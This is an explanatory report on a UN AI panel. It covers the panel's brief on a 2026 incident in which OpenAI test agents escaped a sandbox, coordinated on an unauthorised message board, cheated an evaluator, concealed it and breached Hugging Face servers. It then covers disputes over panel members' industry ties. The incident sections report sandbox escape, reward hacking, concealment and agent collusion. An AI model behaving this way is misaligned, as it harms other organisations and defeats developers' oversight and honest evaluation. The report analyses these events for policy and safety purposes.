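The panel found that between May and July, the agents got around the network restrictions and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five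 days.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both missed chances to stop the attack. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping the sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. In July, Hugging Face's security software linked the first signs of an attack but did not rate the alert serious enough to call the staff on duty, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

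The investigators disagree about why the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had probably inferred that the test's answers were on its servers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that they most often joined because they were curious about the scoring program and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of them already had the right answer, but that their written reasoning included the mistaken idea that the grader would also check their method. All three explanations concern the test score, and none involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

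### The three conditions

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release, Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had for years considered dangerous in combination: an AI system has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents started in a test environment, but the Hugging Face servers involved were real.

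The agents' cheating is the evidence of a misaligned goal, because OpenAI wanted an honest measurement and the agents pursued a high score. The panel discusses two ways training can produce such behaviour. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, like a student who memorises a leaked answer sheet. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself, like a student who changes the marks in the teacher's book.

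Capability is the easiest condition to establish, because the agents got out of the sandbox and into another company's systems, which a weaker model with the same goal could not have done.

The environment allowed this because OpenAI had disabled safeguards, left the agents a way to communicate and not acted on the early signs. The panel says the "immediate lesson" of the incident is that cybersecurity was overlooked.

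These three conditions are a good checklist, because removing any one of them would have prevented the breach. But they are a poor measure of danger. Finding them behind a breach that has already happened is no more surprising than finding motive, means and opportunity behind a burglary, large or small. It matters more which condition will be hardest to remove next time, and the panel says it will be the goal.

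### From one incident to future agents

The panel separates what happened this summer from what might happen later. Its account of the events is well supported because both companies and the outside investigators agree on most of them.

According to the press release, the "more insidious and grave concern" is that the way companies train agents today can leave them with their own goals, and that such agents may disregard safety instructions they have understood and then conceal it. This probably happens because developers reward agents for results. If an agent gets the result by cheating and nobody notices, training strengthens the cheating. If developers catch only clumsy attempts, training may favour cheating that is better hidden.

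OpenAI's own report supports part of this. In it, OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and warns that persistence, a useful quality in an agent, can make misalignment worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have unintentionally contributed. However, one company's hacking tests, run with safeguards off, can't show how often agents elsewhere behave this way. The panel draws on wider research for that, and Bengio says the incident is "not an isolated observation".

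The panel's claims about more capable agents are inferences. Greater ability helps a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal its actions, so stopping this summer's agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The panel also leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. A failure at one company could then spread to others and across borders.

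The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and the panel found no reliable estimate. It also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That is fair, because a lack of good forecasts is no reason to panic or to feel reassured.

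The publicity was less careful than the brief. The press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is much stronger than saying nobody knows whether safeguards will keep working. A UN News story, Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), then described "firewalls" as unravelling. Its headline also said the panel had called for stronger safeguards, although the brief makes no recommendations.

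### Lessons from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

The panel offers governments a review of practices in other dangerous industries rather than recommendations. Qinghua Lu, the panel's Australian member, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity all use incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. The panel also looked at nuclear power.

The case for incident reporting is that no company or country sees enough failures to recognise every pattern. In this breach, for example, Hugging Face knew about the attack by 16 July but had not identified the attacker. The attacker was in OpenAI's own test environment, and OpenAI took another four days to connect it to the attack. A shared reporting system might have shortened that delay.

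Layered safeguards, or "defence in depth", rely on one barrier to stop what another lets through. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all three will fail together only once in a thousand times. But if one skill gets an agent past all of them, the combined risk could be close to one in ten. OpenAI similarly concluded in its report that security controls must be independent of one another.

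Lu doubted that the old practices would be enough for agents that are more capable, more autonomous and harder to monitor. Independent testing can be less reliable for an AI model than for an aircraft engine, because the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. The panel had reported in July that models increasingly do recognise tests. Lu therefore wanted "system-level assurance", meaning evidence that both the AI and the system around it are safe. Nobody yet knows how to provide such evidence for the most capable agents.

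The panel also considered civil liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause and so gives them a reason to prevent it. Insurers could give them another reason, for instance by charging careless companies more. But courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and the losses might be too large for one company to cover.

### Misalignment or ordinary carelessness?

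Two critics of the July report and a co-author argued in October that the panel had mistaken a corporate failure for a problem with the model. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) wrote that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. They argued that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and barely enforces the rules. They also questioned the choice of this case because, they said, presenting it as a new kind of risk draws attention away from who built the system and why its security was poor.

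Plenty of evidence supports this reading. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in IANS Research, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026). OpenAI also reported that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Security researchers called the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable (Constantin, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the isolation and the tools belonged to the system around the model, which a company can change without retraining the model.

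But while poor security explains how the agents got in, it doesn't explain why they tried. Some agents refused to attack even though they worked in the same badly secured environment as those that did, so the environment alone did not determine whether an agent attacked. OpenAI's finding that most agents already had the right answer also weakens the claim that they had no other way to succeed. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes experiments in which agents likewise broke limits during legitimate tasks that they could have solved without doing so.

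Others thought OpenAI had made the incident sound too ordinary. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company saw the problem as "mostly prosaic" and published almost none of the models' reasoning.

The security explanation is more useful for this breach, because better isolation would have prevented it and engineers know how to provide that. It helps less with agents in everyday use, because an agent that answers email or repairs software needs access to real systems. Küsters takes a middle position in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, arguing that the risk comes from how much freedom to act people give the model. That is a sensible place to start, but customers pay for agents because of that freedom. The panel's point is that the more access agents have, the more depends on what they do with it.

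The two sides also disagree less than it seems. The panel names careless security as the immediate lesson, and in its disclaimer on language it attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Tucker and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the panel doesn't keep to that disclaimer. The panel attributes a motive to the agents when it writes that they "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. Since Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI each proposed a different motive, the panel should have been more cautious. But Tucker and colleagues go too far the other way if they mean that the agents' messages reveal nothing beyond plausible text, because hundreds of agents exchanged those messages during a real attack, whatever lay behind them.

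They prefer liability as the remedy and say it already gives governments enough reason to act, without relying on contested forecasts of catastrophe. They are right that nobody has to believe in human extinction to hold a company responsible for breaking into another company's servers. But existing law may not be adequate. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to hold companies responsible for what their systems do. In Europe, the incident probably did not have to be reported under the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product goes on sale, according to *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters). Reuters (December 2026) cited a 4 December Bloomberg report that the European Commission nevertheless planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

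### How quickly the panel worked

The panel worked quickly for a group of 40 unpaid people. It published its brief ten weeks after the breach, two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and 26 days after OpenAI and METR released their reports. AI agents were not among the topics Ressa had listed for briefs in June, so the members were also willing to change their plans.

The brief gave ministers a single account of the breach two days before the UN Security Council discussed it. Governments already knew about the breach, so the brief was not quite the timely red flag that Rokach had asked for in March. The July report came closer to an early warning, but it was too general for anyone at OpenAI or Hugging Face to know from it what to look for.

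Because it worked quickly, the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". It promised to post updates at the same link and list the earlier versions below, which lets readers see what the members correct. The press release also contains a harmless slip, printing one of Lu's sentences twice.

The evidence had important limits. The panel relied on an independent investigation by three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The trouble began in May, so the panel depended heavily on the company's own account of the first several weeks.

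Oweke had cautioned that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The press release stresses that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, but it mentions no other outside review. Even if the panel is independent of the UN, its work still needs criticism from other scientists. A few outside reviewers, including one who thought the incident was mainly a security failure, might have caught the language about willing sacrifice even in a week.

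### The response at the UN and elsewhere

On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The brief made no recommendations, but Bengio made several in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, require liability insurance and make developers report all security incidents. He also called the dangers "real and imminent", although the panel had declined to estimate their timing. Bengio is free to give his personal views, but in June he had warned the General Assembly that recommendations would politicise the panel, and two days after the brief came out, news reports were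 introducing him as the panel's co-chair. A government that opposes licensing now has an easy excuse to dismiss the brief along with his proposals.

The company heads supported some of the practices the panel had reviewed. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and quick reporting of AI incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for states to evaluate advanced models, along with narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe. OpenAI had called the breach a "warning shot" and paused some training projects while it improved security.

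Governments did not move much closer together. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China called for shared governance. Yet the two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The deal fits the panel's argument that incidents cross borders, though nothing suggests the brief caused it. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The disclosure probably did more than any report to make the subject concrete.

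Dozens of companies led by Nvidia responded in July, well before the brief, by forming an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence, Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Safety advocates worried that open models would soon be able to carry out similar attacks, without enforceable safeguards. But Küsters noted that defenders had used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain this attack.

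Researchers and public bodies took up the brief quickly. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a paper from the same month, cites it. Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission's *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026) presented it to readers in English and Arabic on 3 October. The panel's next brief, in November, was on capacity-building, the subject developing countries had requested since before the panel existed.

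## The dispute over members' ties to AI companies and their funders

On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel released its brief on OpenAI's agents, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation of the panel. Its reporter wrote that the panel had close ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Governments had been asking since June how the panel handles such conflicts, and the co-chairs had given them few details.

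### What members disclose, and who sees it

The UN says members must disclose any interest that could create a conflict. Shares in an AI company or a research grant from one would clearly count. The resolution sets no timetable for updating these disclosures and names nobody to assess them.

Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on Bengio's overlapping roles, writes that the selection process included an assessment of candidates' declarations before their nomination, and measures such as recusal where necessary. Recusal means staying out of any work that touches on the interest, so a member with shares in Nvidia, for example, might leave the passage on computer chips to others. Kahl offers the process as an example of good practice, and as described, it is. But the panel has not published which members, if any, agreed to recuse themselves, or from what work, so readers of a passage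 on chips can't tell whether a shareholder helped write it.

The July report doesn't include members' declarations either, as Tucker and colleagues pointed out a week after it appeared. It names the panel's donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group of eBay's founder. But it doesn't give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. Tucker and colleagues found it awkward that a panel worried about the power of rich countries and technology firms should depend on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They stressed that this was not evidence that donors had captured the panel.

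Their own article discloses such ties in a short note at the end, which lists Dignum's past role on the Advisory Body and the lab's funders. The editor adds that the website publishing the article has also received Omidyar money. Disclosure this brief lets readers decide for themselves how much the ties matter.

### What the EU asked in June

When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, the EU's delegate said that many members had affiliations with major technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes, and asked how the panel managed potential conflicts of interest in practice, according to UN Transcripts. The delegate also asked how the panel kept organisations affiliated with members out of its internal deliberations, and how it avoided bias when it consulted outside experts informally. The Group of 77 asked about conflicts of interest too, and Pakistan wanted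 safeguards because large technology companies play such a big part in AI research.

Ressa answered that the UN had chosen the members for balance by discipline, gender and region, and that they serve as individuals. She said they draft collectively and any of them can object to the wording. She added that the panel's legitimacy depends on continued contact with every region, especially developing countries.

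These are decent reasons to expect a balanced report, but none is a procedure for handling a conflict of interest. Regional balance doesn't determine what happens when a member with a Google grant drafts a paragraph about Google. Ressa did not mention declarations, which the rules require, or recusal, which by Kahl's account the UN had provided for. She may have run short of time, since she and Bengio were answering more than 30 delegations at the end of a long meeting.

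She had been franker in her opening speech. She said that governments and the companies that pay for much AI research still exert a pull on a panel of 40 experts. "We felt it," she added, and said the panel had "held the line". She gave no example of the pressure or of how members had resisted it.

None of Ressa's four points dealt with organisations affiliated with members. Mila, whose people helped with the July report, is the kind of organisation the EU had in mind, because Bengio founded it. Mila's announcement doesn't show that anyone there sat in on the panel's debates, which is very different from checking references for a co-chair.

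### Four company employees, and other business interests

Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The United Nations list of members supports his count:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral of France leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* gives her title as senior director for research and engineering.
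- Maximilian Nickel of Germany is a research director at Meta, where he works on alignment and the democratic governance of advanced AI.
- Silvio Savarese of Italy is chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells business software.

Savarese is also a professor at Stanford, so the count depends on treating Salesforce as his main employer, which seems fair for a chief scientist.

None of the four is American. The panel's two American citizens both work at universities, so the limit of two members per nationality did not restrict how many members work for American companies. A separate limit of two members per affiliation restricted the number from each company but not the total, so 20 companies could in theory have filled the whole panel.

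The figure of four out of 40 also understates the members' business interests. At least a dozen members work for a company or have founded one. Andrei Neznamov, whose state ties drew an objection from Ukraine, works for Sberbank. Román Orús of Spain co-founded Multiverse Computing, which works on AI and quantum computing, and is its chief scientific officer. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates is a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Piotr Sankowski of Poland co-founded MIM Solutions. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but has since moved to a public laboratory. The official biographies don't show who still owns shares.

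A small company can create a more direct conflict of interest than a large one. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Lelapa AI, which builds language technology for Africans. One of the panel's main findings is that AI works poorly in most languages, and a government that acts on that finding may well buy from companies like his. The finding is among the best supported in the report, and his knowledge of the subject is a good reason to have him on the panel. His biography mentions the company.

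No biography mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic. But Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, as Google is in Anthropic, so an employee who owns Microsoft or Google shares has a small indirect stake in a business the panel has assessed.

### What Byline Times alleged and what the UN acknowledged

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel was only "supposedly independent" because it was close to donors who had put money into two companies it had assessed: Anthropic, whose Mythos model was prominent in the July report, and OpenAI, the subject of the September brief. This differs from Oweke's concern about employers, because a scientist with no job or shares at an AI company could still depend on a donor who made money from one.

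Ahmed's headline puts one word in quotation marks, "conflicts". An admission by the UN that some members have conflicting interests would not mean that those interests changed a finding or that anyone broke a rule. It would be odd if none of the 40 AI experts had such interests, and the Assembly required disclosure because it expected that some would. If Kahl's account of the selection is right, the UN probably knew about certain interests, thought it could manage them and kept the details private. This is an inference, and the UN could replace it with facts by publishing the declarations.

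In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes this kind of tie among organisations that test AI models, rather than on the UN panel. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which then pay supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move between all of them. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with a charity funded by oil investors paying a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect oil companies.

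He expects two replies: that some donors have given their shares to charity, and that former employees have sold theirs. Neither satisfies him, because he thinks independence depends both on whether anyone actually interferes and on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the arrangement. The United Kingdom made a similar point in February, when it called trust in the panel's independence an "essential" ingredient of its legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

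Such money could reach the panel in two ways, one of which is through a member's own organisation. The early backers of LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, included Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. LawZero also won a British government grant of up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project, a research fund financed by government, industry and charities. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board. According to Kahl, a minister told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but the minister did not answer a question about which interests its members had declared. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not as allegations against Bengio.

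Ties to AI companies and their funders could also affect the panel through the evidence it uses. Two of the three outside investigators the September brief relied on came from METR, which Bak-Coleman includes in his network of connected organisations. The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents had attacked, so they were not simply repeating the company's account. But the panel's independence depends partly on theirs, and a register of members' interests would not cover them.

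### Whether the ties show in the panel's work

Tucker and colleagues argue that the July report's emphasis on advanced models and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They object that readers can't tell whether the report emphasizes a subject because it matters most or because of who took part. They don't doubt the prominent members' integrity.

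This criticism has some merit. The panel's first thematic brief was on loss of control, one of Bengio's main concerns, and Ressa told the Assembly in June that the panel had relied on Bengio's International AI Safety Report for its account of AI's abilities and risks. If both reports warn of the same danger, a minister may think two separate groups agree when one partly drew on the other. Still, an attack by hundreds of AI agents would have been an obvious subject for any scientific panel.

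Another criticism is that the panel trusts companies' claims about themselves. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, traces the report's claims about Mythos to two pages published by Anthropic and a post from Mozilla, which had taken part in Anthropic's programme for using the model. It calls this a "closed circle". It also claims that the evidence stops at 7 April, but the number of bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox covers the whole month.

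The main criticism is fair, since a company has an incentive to make its product sound powerful, but members' jobs are a poor explanation for the problem. None of them works for Anthropic, and few people outside the company and its partners had access to Mythos. Forty academics with no industry ties would have had the same three sources. Either group could have added a sentence warning readers about those sources.

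The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group based in Thailand, accused the panel of describing the harm that chatbots do to children while avoiding the cause, which the group said was profit. The panel does seem reluctant to blame particular companies. It did not name the company whose chatbot a 14-year-old had talked to before his death, which could reflect deference to industry or ordinary caution about a dispute that had gone to court. But the panel's report does address the industry's power, warning that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Three of those firms, Microsoft, Google and Meta, employ members of the panel.

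Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that much of the expertise is in industry or depends on its money. This is true, and Oweke, who is no defender of the companies, makes the same point about money, but adds that this funding skews research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. Company employees also know things outsiders don't, such as which of the company's published tests its engineers take seriously. The IPCC has let oil company scientists help write its reports for similar reasons. AI researchers are scarce in Africa, and many of the best work for foreign firms. A ban on company employees would have excluded one of the panel's few African members who work on the continent.

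However, the panel can consult people from industry without making them members. An engineer from Meta can explain a safety test to a working group and leave before the group decides what to write about it.

A second defence is that the 40 members check one another. This works well against a single member's interest but badly against one that many members share. If Barral tried to soften a criticism of Google, the 39 others could object, and she could not block the report. But if 25 members had research grants from technology companies, they might all overlook the same question without any pressure. Only the members' declarations would show how many have such grants, and the public can't see them, so it can't judge how well this defence works.

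Outsiders also don't know which of the seven working groups the four company employees joined. If they were spread out, they would have had little influence on any chapter. If all four were in the same group, they would have been a majority in one of average size, which was five or six people, though other members could still have read and challenged their drafts.

The last defence is that the panel has criticised the companies, and would not have published its September brief if it took orders from OpenAI. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the brief faulted OpenAI's security, and that two days later Bengio called for governments to license the most advanced AI as they do nuclear power.

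That is good evidence against the simplest kind of bias, in which members protect the companies that pay them. It is weaker evidence about the funders' influence. Many donors to AI safety research want governments to worry about losing control of AI, and a brief on rogue agents would please them even if it embarrassed a company they had invested in. So if the money has any effect, it may lead the panel to favour catastrophic risks over less dramatic subjects such as wages and water use. The panel had promised a brief on the environment, but the one on loss of control came first. OpenAI's breach explains that order well enough, but the panel's choice of topics over the next two years will be a better test of the funders' influence than any single brief.

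### How other scientific bodies handle conflicts

Scientific bodies differ widely in how much they publish about their experts' interests. The comparison below uses information from Tucker and colleagues and from the European Commission, which runs a separate panel of 60 experts to help enforce the EU's AI Act.

| Body | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert's declaration, in a searchable database |
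| EU AI Act panel | All members' declarations and biographies, in one document |
| World Health Organization | Members' interests, ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | No individual declarations; a standing committee reviews them in confidence |
| UN AI panel | Short biographies, but no declarations |

Like the UN panel, the IPCC keeps declarations private, but it has a written policy and a committee to apply it. The policy covers only current interests (IPCC, 2024). An expert must disclose having applied for a job at an oil company, for example, but not the possibility of applying some day. The policy covers professional interests only if they are significant and relevant. These may include senior editorial roles, seats on companies' advisory committees, and board memberships at non-profits or advocacy groups. Anyone in doubt can ask a designated IPCC body for advice.

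By that standard, Bengio would probably have to declare his roles at LawZero and the International AI Safety Report. The UN's one-sentence rule is wider because it covers any interest that "could create" a conflict, but it gives no examples, so two honest members with identical grants could disagree about whether to declare them. Governments wrote the IPCC's policy in their plenary, but Oweke points out that the UN panel's leaders have to write their own rules. That could leave Bengio and Ressa deciding how to treat their own interests.

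The EU's panel is stricter about membership as well. Most of its experts work at universities and the others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society, with no mention of company employees. This makes sense because its members, unlike the UN panel's, can alert regulators to a dangerous model, and a warning could cost a company a lot of money. Members can still have past ties to AI companies, though, as Miles Brundage, one of the EU's experts, used to work at OpenAI.

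Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, is a member of both panels. The EU publishes his declaration of interests, but the UN does not. Sixty experts accepted the EU's terms, so publication evidently doesn't deter all qualified experts. It could be harder for UN members who live under repressive governments or would have to reveal a relative's finances. The UN panel could publish members' jobs, grants and shareholdings in AI companies, and keep more personal details confidential.

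Tucker and colleagues think publication alone is not enough. They want a standing committee on conflicts with rules for recusal, balanced teams of authors, and pooled funding so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a simpler rule, a limit of three experts with industry ties in any working group. The panel could adopt this limit now without removing any members. Under the Initiative's proposal, companies and civil society would each have had a separate advisory council.

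The panel could also report on conflicts without identifying the people involved. The UN's Convention on Biological Diversity publishes the potential conflicts it finds among nominated experts and how it handled them. In two cases, nominees declared interests that could have led a reasonable person to doubt their objectivity, and the convention's staff did not select them. The AI panel could similarly publish how many members had declared an interest in an AI company, how many had stayed out of a discussion because of it, and what that discussion was about.
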